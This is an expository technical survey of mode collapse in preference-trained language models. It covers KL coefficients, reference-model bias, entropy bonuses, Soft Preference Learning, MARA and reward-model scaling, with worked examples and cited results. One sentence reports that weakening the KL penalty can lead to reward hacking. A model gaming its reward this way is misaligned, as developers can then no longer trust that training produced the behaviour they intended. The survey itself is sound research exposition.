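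The difference shows up even in very short answers. Suppose a model begins with "coffee" 60% of the time and "tea" 40%. After "coffee", it continues "with milk" 70% of the time and "without milk" 30%, while "tea" ends the answer. The full answers then have these probabilities at a temperature of one and at a temperature of two:

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Token-level temperature 2 | Sequence-level temperature 2 |
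|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee with milk | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| Tea | 40% | 45% | 37% |
| Coffee without milk | 18% | 22% | 25% |

Token-level temperature makes tea the most likely answer, because an answer loses probability at each uncertain step and tea has only one such step. Sequence-level temperature brings the probabilities of the three answers closer together but never changes their order. In a response of several hundred tokens, token-level temperature also gives the model several hundred chances to pick a strange token, and each strange token makes the text that follows worse.

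The practical drawback is that sequence-level temperature must be set during training. A user can change the token-level temperature for each request, but each value of α/β in SPL requires training a separate model.

### What the experiments found

In their first experiments, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness votes. They kept β at 0.1 and trained models with α/β between 1 and 11. For comparison, they sampled from a DPO model at token-level temperatures from 1 to 1.5, and at higher temperatures with three common filters that discard improbable tokens.

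They measured quality in three ways: wins against GPT-4's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark, average score from a separate reward model, and cross-entropy with the reference. Their three measures of diversity were the distance between the responses' embeddings and a language model's separate ratings of how much the responses differed in logic and in content. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with plain temperature for all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures, and it also beat the filtered versions for six of them.

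Quality fell as α/β rose, but the output was never mostly nonsense, even at the highest settings. DPO became incoherent much sooner. When prompted for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept reusing one name, Dr. Amelia, and at a temperature of 1.4 it drifted into strings of broken words. SPL at α/β = 2 varied the names and stayed readable.

The team also tested opinions by collecting 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and having a language model rate how strongly each response agreed with the statement. Responses from SPL at α/β = 2 varied about as much as those from DPO at a temperature of 1.4, and more than those from standard DPO. But the team didn't compare the responses with a survey of real people, so the experiments show that a larger α widens the range of answers, but not whether it moves the shares closer to those of any population.

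The second set of experiments concerned mathematics, where variety helps if a model gets many attempts and a checker can recognize a correct one. The team started from a Mistral-7B model and followed the Zephyr recipe on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-generated preferences, but with β raised from 0.01 to 0.1. They drew 200 problems each from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), generated 128 solutions per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct. A GSM8K problem was hard if another Mistral model needed more than 64 attempts to solve it. On the hard problems, the results were:

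| Method | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 128 attempts | MATH, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 1.43% | 48.75% | 27.99% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 1.24% | 54.07% | 30.62% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 0.59% | 21.66% | 21.31% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.1 | 1.24% | 58.34% | 29.16% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.2 | 0.91% | 43.07% | 31.91% |

Standard DPO is the best method on GSM8K with one attempt, but its advantage is concentrated on a few problems. If it had a 1.43% chance of solving each hard problem per attempt, 128 attempts would solve 84% of them. It solved only 49%, partly because 30–40% of its 128 solutions repeated earlier ones. SPL at α/β = 1.1 has a slightly lower average chance per attempt but spreads it over more problems.

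These gains are modest and depend on the setting. On hard GSM8K problems, SPL leads DPO with a token temperature of 1.1 by about four points, and raising α/β from 1.1 to 1.2 puts SPL below standard DPO. The hard problems are also only some of the 200, and standard DPO did best on medium-difficulty problems at every number of attempts. With min-p sampling added, which drops tokens far less probable than the most likely one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

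Omura and colleagues found less support for adding entropy. They also followed the Zephyr recipe, changing only the weight on entropy, and averaged three training runs. Lowering α/β from 1 to 0.9 raised GSM8K accuracy from 26.4% to 28.8%, though the runs varied by about two points. Scores on coding, general knowledge and instruction-following also rose a little. Less entropy helped on GSM8K with repeated attempts too. A ratio of 1.1 did better only on coding problems with more than 100 attempts. They also tested low sampling temperatures, and standard DPO usually did best on GSM8K at a temperature of 0.5. Slocum and colleagues compared SPL only with DPO at temperatures of 1 and above, so the comparison may favour SPL on the easier problems.

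The last set of experiments tested calibration, meaning whether a model that assigns 70% probability to its answers is right about 70% of the time. The team measured the probabilities each model assigned to the letters A to D on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. DPO made the model less calibrated than it had been before preference training. Raising α/β steadily reduced the calibration error, which soon fell below its level before preference training, and ratios slightly above one also improved accuracy. This fits the claim that a small coefficient makes a policy overconfident, but it is weak evidence for sequence-level temperature. When the answer is a single letter, sequence-level and ordinary temperature are nearly the same, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature corrects such cases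 well.

### Why the proportional setting did not perform best

With β at 0.1, each vote counts exactly once when α/β is 10, the proportional setting. The best results came at ratios well below that, between standard training and the proportional setting. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the votes may be one reason. If some disagreement comes from mistakes, amplifying the majority corrects them, much as a majority vote would. They point to the 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF and cite other work that attributes much of it to random error.

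That figure is weak support. It is the rate between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, whom Anthropic chose for their writing, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). It also does not cover the mathematics experiments, which used AI-generated preferences.

Suppose voters split 75/25 and all the minority votes are mistakes. By the optimum formula, the policy at α = 0.1 gives the worse response once in about 59,000 answers. Raising α/β to 1.2 makes α 0.12, and the worse response then appears once in about 9,500 answers, so the policy still corrects almost all of the voters' mistakes. Yet this small increase in α/β cut single-attempt accuracy on easy GSM8K problems from 34.2% to 21.9%. Closer votes don't explain the drop either, because with a 55/45 split, the share of answers that match the majority's choice only falls from 88% to 84%.

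A likelier cause is that raising α/β also flattens the reference, which supplies much of the model's fluency and its ability to reason step by step. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the reference gives 99% probability to the one sensible token and one in a million to each of 10,000 others. Raising these probabilities to the power 1/1.2 and rescaling them increases the chance of a wrong token from 1% to 9%. At the proportional setting, where the power is 0.1, a wrong token is almost certain. DPO's accuracy on the easy problems also fell when the team raised the token temperature without changing the training, to 26.4% at a temperature of 1.1 and 15.6% at 1.2.

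This simplified calculation ignores the reward and predicts far more nonsense than the SPL models produced. This may be partly because the DPO-style loss only compares responses in the dataset, where garbled strings never appear, so a model that starts out fluent gets little direct training to make them more probable. Noise could still matter near α = 1, where a policy trained on the 75/25 vote would give the mistaken response a quarter of the time.

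Setting both α and β to one would help separate the explanations, because the vote odds would not be amplified and the reference would keep its full weight. But Slocum and colleagues ran all their main comparisons at β = 0.1. They found that raising β from Zephyr's 0.01 to 0.1 in standard DPO substantially improved problem-solving, even though it reduced the power on the vote odds from 100 to 10. In that range, amplifying the majority less did no harm when the reference kept its full weight.

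## The view that the reference model is to blame

Setting the KL coefficient β to one is not enough to make the trained model match the vote shares. Xiao and colleagues assume β = 1 and a reward model that has learned every vote share perfectly. Even then, the optimal policy's probabilities differ from the vote shares unless the reference model gives both responses the same probability. They call this error an algorithmic bias, since neither more votes nor a better reward model would remove it. It is separate from typicality bias, which is the voters' own preference for familiar text.

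At β = 1, the identity for two responses becomes

log-odds of π* = log-odds of π_ref + log-odds of the vote share.

For the drink vote, where 70% prefer coffee, different reference policies lead to these results:

| Coffee's share under the reference | Reference odds | Coffee's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 70% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 95.5% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 20.6% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.6% |
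| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2.3% |

Training multiplies the odds of coffee by 7/3 in every row, so the results differ only because the reference models differ. If the reference suggests tea nine times in ten, the trained policy still suggests tea about four times in five, although most voters prefer coffee.

If the reference gives one of the two responses almost no probability, that response nearly vanishes after training too. Xiao and colleagues count both this and the collapse caused by a small coefficient as preference collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) nevertheless concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response that the reference can produce keeps some probability at the optimum. But that probability could be as low as one in a million, and a user would almost never see the response.

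A reference model that matches the voters' preferences also causes an error. If it suggests coffee 70% of the time, training multiplies its odds of 7/3 by the voters' odds of 7/3, and the trained policy suggests coffee 84.5% of the time. On Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, this counts the same evidence twice, once in the prior and once in the reward. Some double counting seems likely in practice. For InstructGPT, one group of contractors wrote the demonstrations behind the reference policy and ranked the answers behind the reward, so their tastes influenced both.

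Repeated training on the same vote counts it again each time. Suppose a developer starts from a uniform reference and trains on the vote three times, each time using the latest policy as the new reference. Coffee's share is 70% after the first round, 84.5% after the second and 92.7% after the third, with β equal to one throughout.

### Why no single coefficient corrects the skew

We can ask which coefficient would make the output match the vote for a given reference. Setting the log-odds of π* equal to those of the vote share and solving for β gives

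β = logit(p) / (logit(p) − logit(ref)),

where p is coffee's vote share and ref is its share under the reference. For the 70/30 vote, the results are:

| Coffee's share under the reference | β that gives coffee 70% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.156 |
| 10% | 0.278 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 1.92 |
| 70% | No finite value |
| 90% | No positive value |

The matching coefficient depends on both the vote and the reference, so it varies by prompt, but a training run normally uses one β for all prompts. If the reference model produces coffee, the majority option, 10% of the time, a coefficient of 0.278 makes the trained model match the vote. With the same vote and coefficient, the trained model produces coffee 95.5% of the time if the reference is uniform, and 17.5% of the time if the reference produces it 1% of the time.

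When the reference favours coffee more than the voters do, the formula gives a negative coefficient, which would reward distance from the reference and make the matching policy the worst under the objective instead of the best. With any positive coefficient, training moves the policy from the reference toward the majority's choice, so it can't bring coffee down from the reference's 90% to the voters' 70%. Training can't correct the reference on a tied vote either, because the vote's log-odds are zero and the policy keeps the reference odds at every positive β.

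A small coefficient lets the votes overcome a skewed reference. At β = 0.1, the vote odds of 7/3 for coffee become 4,784 to 1, which outweighs a reference that prefers tea by 99 to 1. The policy then suggests coffee 98% of the time, leaving tea with 2% even though it received 30% of the votes. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because raising β amplifies the majority's preference less but gives the reference more influence.

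Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a small β causes collapse when the reward is perfect, but they expect its effect to be minor with real rewards. They argue that β can correct a badly scaled reward because the policy depends on r/β. This is true in principle, but they also say that reward models typically overfit the votes. Overfitting usually makes reward gaps too large, and shrinking them takes a β above 1, but their experiments used 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

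Stopping training early has a similar limitation, because each prompt would need a different stopping time. Xiao and colleagues object that the target stays biased however long training lasts, though a policy could still pass through the right answer on its way there. With a 10% reference and β = 0.1, for instance, coffee's share climbs from 10% toward 99.8% and crosses 70% at some point. With a 90% reference, the share never passes through 70% because it starts above that and rises.

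### Why developers can't use a uniform reference

A uniform reference would solve the problem for two fixed responses, but a language model samples from an enormous number of strings. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 responses of exactly ten tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

Suppose a trillion of those responses made sense. For half of the policy's output to be sensible at β = 1, sensible text would need a reward about 76 units higher than gibberish. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that large means people choose the sensible text about 10^33 times for every time they choose the gibberish. No dataset could establish a preference that strong, and longer responses would require even larger gaps. Ordinary RLHF doesn't need such a gap because the reference model makes gibberish improbable before training begins.

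Real reference models are far from uniform even among sensible responses, partly because of length. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If those average one half, a 20-token response is about a million times as probable as a 40-token one. Suppose the longer response suggests coffee and 70% of voters prefer it. At β = 1, the optimal policy still produces the shorter response 449,000 times as often. Even at β = 0.1, it produces the shorter one 219 times as often. Responses of equal length can also differ widely in probability. If the tokens of one 100-token response are on average 5% more probable than those of another, the whole response is 131 times as probable.

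Xiao and colleagues looked for this imbalance in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta. For each prompt, they generated two responses and calculated what fraction of their combined probability belonged to the first. Under the reference models, the fraction was usually close to zero or one. The reward models' predicted vote shares for the same pairs were much more evenly spread. The team suspects differences in length are responsible, but says the exact cause is unclear.

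### Wordings and answers

These measurements compare exact strings, but people voting on a drink mostly care whether the answer is coffee or tea. A reference model can assign equal probability to every wording but unequal probability to the two answers, or the reverse.

In the earlier example with two wordings for coffee and one for tea, a uniform reference and β = 1 turned a 70% vote for coffee into 82% of the outputs. A third coffee wording raises this to 87.5%. The reference is then uniform over the four wordings, which gives coffee a total probability of three quarters. A reference neutral between the drinks would give tea a probability of one half and each coffee wording one sixth, and the trained policy would then produce coffee answers 70% of the time.

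This works in general when all wordings of an answer have the same reward. Their probabilities add up, and the formula for the optimum applies directly to answers:

π*(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β).

Extreme imbalances between individual responses can therefore be harmless. A reference might give half its probability to one short coffee response and divide the other half equally among 1,000 tea responses. The coffee response is then 1,000 times as likely as any one tea response, which would count as severe skew in the measurements on Llama and OPT. But the reference is balanced between the two drinks, and training at β = 1 gives coffee its 70%. Replacing this reference with a uniform distribution over all 1,001 responses would cut coffee's share after training to 0.2%.

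The measurements therefore show that reference models assign very uneven probabilities to different strings, but not how biased the models are toward particular answers. To find that out, a researcher would have to sample many responses to the same prompt and count how many suggest each drink.

### Which penalties match the votes

If the KL penalty fails with a skewed reference, another penalty might succeed. As mentioned earlier, Xiao and colleagues prove that among penalties that depend only on the policy's probability for a response, only an entropy bonus with a weight of one matches the votes. The proof starts from the objective for k possible responses with probabilities π₁ to π_k,

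Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i)),

where R is an unknown smooth function. At a maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so the derivative must be the same for every response:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = λ.

A matching policy has probabilities proportional to e^r_i, which means that r_i = log π_i + c, with the same constant c for every response. Substituting this gives

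R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) + log π_i = λ − c.

The right-hand side is the same for all responses to the prompt, so the left-hand side must take equal values at any two probabilities that occur in the same policy. Any two probabilities that add up to less than one can occur together, with a third response taking the remainder. Two larger probabilities can't, but each can occur alongside the same very small one. The left-hand side is therefore a constant, C, for all probabilities. (With only two possible responses this last step fails, and some other penalties also work.)

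The first two terms are the derivative of π · R(π), so

(π · R(π))′ = C − log π.

Integrating both sides and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms have no effect on training because their averages over the policy's outputs are constant. C₁ averages to C₁, and C₂/π contributes π · C₂/π = C₂ for each response, or kC₂ in total. Only −log π remains, and its average is the entropy. Since maximizing reward plus entropy matches the votes, the entropy bonus is both necessary and sufficient.

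A second theorem covers penalties that treat each response differently, as the KL penalty does. C₂ may then vary between responses, but C₁ must still be the same for all of them. At β = 1, the KL penalty contributes −log π(y) + log π_ref(y). Here log π_ref(y) takes the place of C₁, but it is the same for every response only if the reference model is uniform.

Switching to another measure of distance from the reference doesn't help. KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which have the form

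D_f = Σ π_ref(y) · f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. At the optimum, every response with positive probability satisfies r(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = λ. If two responses have equal rewards, f′ must be equal for both. For a strictly convex f, this means that π/π_ref is equal too, so the pair keeps its reference odds. A tied vote with a 90/10 reference therefore produces a 90/10 policy, whichever such divergence the developer chooses.

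Even with a uniform reference, f-divergences other than KL fail to match split preferences. Matching requires a response's probability to grow exponentially with its reward, so f′ has to be a logarithm. f(u) is then u log u plus a linear term that doesn't matter, which gives the ordinary KL divergence.

However, some divergences do protect minorities better at small coefficients. Forward KL averages the log ratio over the reference's outputs instead of the policy's, and GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum:

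π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. With a uniform reference and β = 1, a 70% vote gives coffee 68.3% of the outputs and a 99% vote gives it 90.3%, so the votes don't match. At β = 0.1, though, the 70/30 vote leaves tea with 5.6%, compared with 0.02% under the standard penalty.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a model can still collapse under forward KL. It shows that the responses other than the best one together keep at most β/Δ times their combined share under the reference, where Δ is the smallest reward gap between the best response and any other. Their share in the trained model shrinks roughly in proportion to β, while under standard KL it shrinks exponentially as 1/β grows. For the drink vote and a uniform reference, coffee reaches 99% at a β of about 0.18 with standard KL and about 0.017 with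 forward KL. This slower decline fits the argument in *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that the choice of divergence is a neglected way to preserve diversity, though reducing collapse is easier than matching the votes.

Some methods replace the reward with a game in which the policy tries to win pairwise votes against an opposing policy. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth payoff calculated from the vote shares alone can guarantee that the matching policy is the only equilibrium. Their proof doesn't cover games that also penalize the policy for moving away from the reference model, so such a game might still achieve matching.

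### Keeping the gibberish out

The theorem suggests dropping the reference and maximizing reward plus entropy. Xiao and colleagues tried this and call it preference matching RLHF. It ran into the problem with uniform references. On OPT-1.3B, the trained model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a model that chose each token from 2,344 equally likely ones would have a perplexity of 2,344. Llama-2-7B did much better, with 7.15 against 5.48 for standard RLHF, but one of its published samples repeats the word "thank" over and over. An entropy bonus discourages repetition, so unreliable reward scores or imperfect training probably contributed as well.

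Their solution is a conditional method, which applies the entropy bonus only to responses that resemble natural language. They use the reference to identify these responses. If π_ref(y) is at or above a chosen threshold, the training objective uses

r(y) − log π(y),

and otherwise it uses the standard penalty with β = 1:

r(y) − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

At the optimum, a response above the threshold has weight e^r, and one below it has weight π_ref · e^r. The reference model therefore doesn't affect the relative probabilities of natural responses, but it keeps gibberish improbable. Xiao and colleagues prove that the policy exactly matches the votes among responses above the threshold.

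The threshold can determine whether a minority benefits. Suppose the reference model produces coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%. With a threshold of 5%, both responses qualify and the policy matches the 70/30 vote. With a threshold of 20%, only coffee qualifies, so tea is still weighted by its 10% reference probability while coffee is no longer weighted by its 90%. Coffee then gets 95.9% of the outputs, slightly more than the 95.5% it gets from standard RLHF.

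The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These values make more sense for individual tokens, where the KL penalty is usually calculated, than for whole responses. At most ten responses can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and a response of a hundred tokens will almost never reach it. If the thresholds apply to tokens, the theorem no longer guarantees a match between whole responses. Each token below the threshold would still multiply a response's weight by that token's reference probability, so one unusual word could make the weight 100 times smaller. Although the method reduced the measured mismatch on both models, Xiao and colleagues concede that their test for natural text is somewhat arbitrary.

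Soft Preference Learning takes a middle course, since it shrinks the reference's odds without removing them.

### When correct answers have equal rewards

The influence of the reference is easiest to see when answers earn the same reward. This is common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer and typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As shown earlier, the optimal policy keeps equally rewarded answers at their odds under the reference, whatever the coefficient. If the reference gives one valid proof 99 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whether β is 0.001 or 10. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) regard this as a cause of collapse. Lowering the coefficient removes wrong answers but doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. The same is true for forward KL. Better exploration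 during training wouldn't change this, because the optimal policy itself is skewed.

This property is useful when the reference is already diverse. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with six coefficients between 0.001 and 0.3, using the initial policy as the reference. On the PantryPlan task, the initial policy scored 0.91 on the paper's diversity measure. After training at β = 0.3, the model scored 0.93 and solved 82.5% of the problems within eight attempts. The paper's own method, which retrains the model on correct solutions it found earlier, scored 0.56 for diversity and solved 79.7%. On another task, MathIR, the strong penalty again preserved more diversity than the paper's method (0.099 against 0.039), but the model solved only 20.7% of the problems, compared with 81.6%.

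Dropping the KL penalty is risky too. According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening it can widen the range of correct answers, but it often makes training unstable and leads to reward hacking or lower first-attempt accuracy.

When rewards differ, the coefficient decides whether the reward or the reference wins. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the condition for a tie. Two responses are equally probable at the optimum if

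r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

The preferred answer therefore flips when the coefficient β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in reference log-probability. In their example, one response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The flip should occur at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. When they trained a small model on this problem, its preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The formula makes the higher-reward response 0.79 times as likely as the other at β = 0.15 and 1.8 times as likely at β = 0.10.

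The range of β in which both answers remain common can be narrow. If the reference model answers coffee only 1% of the time and the vote is 70/30 for coffee, the trained model splits evenly at β = 0.184, matches the 70% vote at β = 0.156 and nearly collapses to coffee at β = 0.1.

### Correcting the reward

The tie condition also suggests a remedy. Instead of changing the penalty, a developer can raise the rewards of good but rare answers until they tie with the common ones. GX-Chen and colleagues call this method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It works on each batch of responses as follows:

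1. Choose a reward threshold that separates good responses from the rest.
2. Among the good responses, find the one with the highest reference probability. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

Inserting the new reward into the optimum shows why this works. The weight of a good response becomes

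π_ref(y) · exp(r(z)/β) · π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β),

which no longer depends on y. All good responses are equally probable, while the rest keep their usual weights. The adjustment is often small. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, then at β = 0.1 the rarer one needs a reward of 1.22 instead of 1.

MARA doesn't match divided votes. If both drinks' rewards clear the threshold, the policy suggests each drink half the time, whether coffee won by 51/49 or 99/1. Replacing every reward with β · (r(y) − log π_ref(y)) would match the votes at any β, because the reference cancels and each response is weighted by e^r. But the objective is then β times the sum of reward and entropy, which is equivalent to preference matching RLHF and so also produces gibberish. MARA avoids this by correcting only responses with high rewards.

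That safeguard depends on the reward being reliable. If a learned reward model mistakenly gives a strange string a high score, MARA raises the score further because the string is improbable under the reference. MARA also treats each wording of an answer as a separate string, so an answer with many good wordings gets a larger total share of the probability.

In the first experiment with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B had to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. Across a range of coefficients, all but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

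The reference model can't fully explain the collapse in the ordinary runs. Most of them settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but some settled on 2. With equal rewards, the exact optimum should still favor 1, so something in the training process must have pushed those runs toward 2.

Several papers on RLVR offer explanations for collapse. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that correct solutions with a higher initial probability are more likely to gain from training, and that their absolute gains are proportionally larger. Proportional gains alone would leave the ratio between two solutions unchanged, but unequal chances of gaining change it. If training samples eight answers per prompt, an answer with a 1% probability fails to appear 92% of the time, and the policy can't learn from an answer it hasn't produced. This can happen without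 any KL penalty, since training still starts from the reference. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports collapse even with β set to zero throughout. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the maximization of average reward and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting it.

The coefficient may also matter, even though it cancels in the exact optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that can't represent the ideal policy. Suppose a model that keeps two kinds of answer is wrong 2% of the time, while one that keeps a single kind is always right but has a KL divergence 0.69 higher. The single-answer model scores better when 0.69β is less than 0.02, so when β is below about 0.029. A small coefficient can therefore favour collapse onto one of several equally good answers, because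 a tiny gain in accuracy can outweigh the extra KL penalty.

MARA's other tests had less clear-cut results. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions using a different reward model. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Method | Reward on the test | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
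|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, standard KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The higher test rewards suggest that MARA didn't simply exploit errors in the reward model used for training. The evidence for greater diversity is weaker. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version of MARA clearly produced more distinct answers than RLOO. Neither version restored the semantic diversity the model had before training.

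In drug discovery, the team added MARA to REINVENT, an established method for generating molecules. On one task, the number of unique molecules that met the lower of two quality thresholds rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but a measure of how many structurally different regions the molecules covered fell from 67 to 59.

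## The view that the fitted reward is to blame

A KL coefficient of one reproduces the split in votes only if the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of the vote. Several researchers trace collapse to fitted rewards that don't meet this condition, a problem that arises before the KL penalty has any effect. The gaps can all be too large, a handful of votes can make them grow without limit, and voters who like familiar wording can raise the reward of text that the reference model is already likely to produce.

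### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by s has the same effect as dividing β by s. If the reward gaps are s times the log-odds of the vote and the reference is uniform, the optimal policy raises the vote odds to the power s/β, so it matches the vote when β equals s. If the reward gap for the 70/30 drink vote is 1.69, twice the log-odds of the vote, the policy suggests coffee 84.5% of the time at β = 1 and 70% at β = 2. With a skewed reference, the β that matches the vote is also multiplied by s. If the reference suggests coffee 10% of the time, doubling the rewards raises that β from 0.278 to 0.556.

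In theory, a perfect Bradley–Terry fit has the right scale. But developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks the better response first, and ranking accuracy doesn't depend on scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several responses, since multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which one scores highest. In RLHF, the same multiplication raises the vote odds to the tenth power.

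*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* states the stricter requirement that a reward have a one-to-one linear relationship with the true reward. It also notes that the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't always have a unique solution. Suppose annotators compare coffee with tea and juice with water, but never a drink from one pair with a drink from the other. Adding 5 to the rewards of coffee and tea leaves the loss unchanged, but at β = 1 it multiplies the odds of coffee over juice by 148.

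Published reward models differ in scale. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) tested two leading ones on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. On pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the Skywork model predicted an average vote share of 84%, equivalent to a reward gap of about 1.7. The average gap for Nvidia's Nemotron model on such pairs was 7.33, which would mean a vote of about 1,500 to 1 if read as log-odds. Nemotron's training combines the Bradley–Terry loss with regression on ratings, so its scores aren't really log-odds. But a developer who replaced Skywork with Nemotron and kept the same β would give the votes roughly four times as much weight.

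### What changes the scale

Normalizing the rewards, as Ziegler and colleagues and the Llama 2 team did, divides s by the rewards' standard deviation. If a calibrated reward has a standard deviation of 3, s becomes one third, and Llama 2's coefficient of 0.01 raises the vote odds to the power 33 instead of 100. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the power is 200. Standardizing within each prompt, as in *WorldPM*, makes s differ between prompts. With equal numbers of coffee and tea responses, the reward gap between the two is always 2, so s is 50 for a 51/49 vote and 0.44 for a 99/1 vote, and no single β can correct for both.

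Combining votes by majority also widens the fitted reward gap. According to Zhang and colleagues, it is standard to collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee and five of them vote. Coffee wins the majority 83.7% of the time, so a reward model trained on many such pairs fits a gap of 1.64 instead of 0.847, which makes s 1.93. For splits between 60/40 and 90/10, five-person majorities give an s of 1.9 to 2.2, so majority voting alone roughly doubles the matching coefficient.

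The same team trained some Bradley–Terry models on majority labels and others on every vote. On the MultiPref pairs without opposition, the majority-label model predicted an average vote share of 79%, and the model trained on every vote predicted 67%. In log-odds, the first figure is nearly twice the second. The difference was much smaller on HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset with three to five annotators per pair, where the figures were 75% and 72%.

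Overfitting usually raises s too, and Xiao and colleagues cite work recommending that developers limit training iterations for this reason. They also suggest that β can make up for a badly scaled reward, "acting as a calibration parameter". In their notation, the reward model's predicted vote share depends on r/β instead of r, so the same reward gap of 0.847 means a 70/30 vote at β = 1 and a 99.98/0.02 vote at β = 0.1. With a uniform reference, a policy would then match the reward model's preferences at every β, even when it had collapsed relative to the voters.

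### How well reward models capture a split

The results in *Diverging Preferences* suggest that the error in the reward's scale varies from pair to pair, which makes it harder to fix than a uniform error. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators disagreed, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. The remaining pairs made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. By their analysis, over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so most reflected taste rather than carelessness.

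A calibrated reward model should leave only a small gap between the scores of two responses when annotators are split between them. A model trained on HelpSteer2 to predict ratings on a five-point scale had an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed and 1.34 points on pairs where they strongly preferred opposite responses. The average gap was 0.86 points on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

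The team then tested whether a small reward gap could identify strongly divided pairs, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the models that output a single reward scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including those trained on every vote. Models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response scored between 0.55 and 0.65. The KL coefficient rescales all gaps by the same factor, so it can't shrink only the gaps on divided pairs.

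Calibration on benchmarks is weak evidence that a reward model represents split preferences accurately. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and one is correct. It converted the four rewards into probabilities and checked how often responses with a given probability were correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the relationship was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. But these probabilities concern correctness, so a model could be well calibrated on RewardBench 2 and still give a question of taste that divides people 70/30 a reward gap that implies a 99/1 split.

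Thies and colleagues also found that giving each option a single strength can worsen calibration. On datasets of film ratings and rankings of German political parties, separate classifiers for each pair of options were well calibrated. When the team converted the classifiers' predictions into Plackett–Luce strengths, with one number per option as in a reward model, the resulting pairwise predictions were poorly calibrated.

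### Estimating the scale from repeated votes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that anyone who needs calibrated probabilities from a reward model must add a calibration step. To estimate s, a developer can collect votes from several people on pairs that the reward model didn't see in training. Suppose n people vote on a pair, a share p chooses the first response, and the reward gap is Δ. The predicted share is σ(Δ/s), and the best estimate of s minimizes

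−Σ n [p log σ(Δ/s) + (1−p) log σ(−Δ/s)], summed over the pairs.

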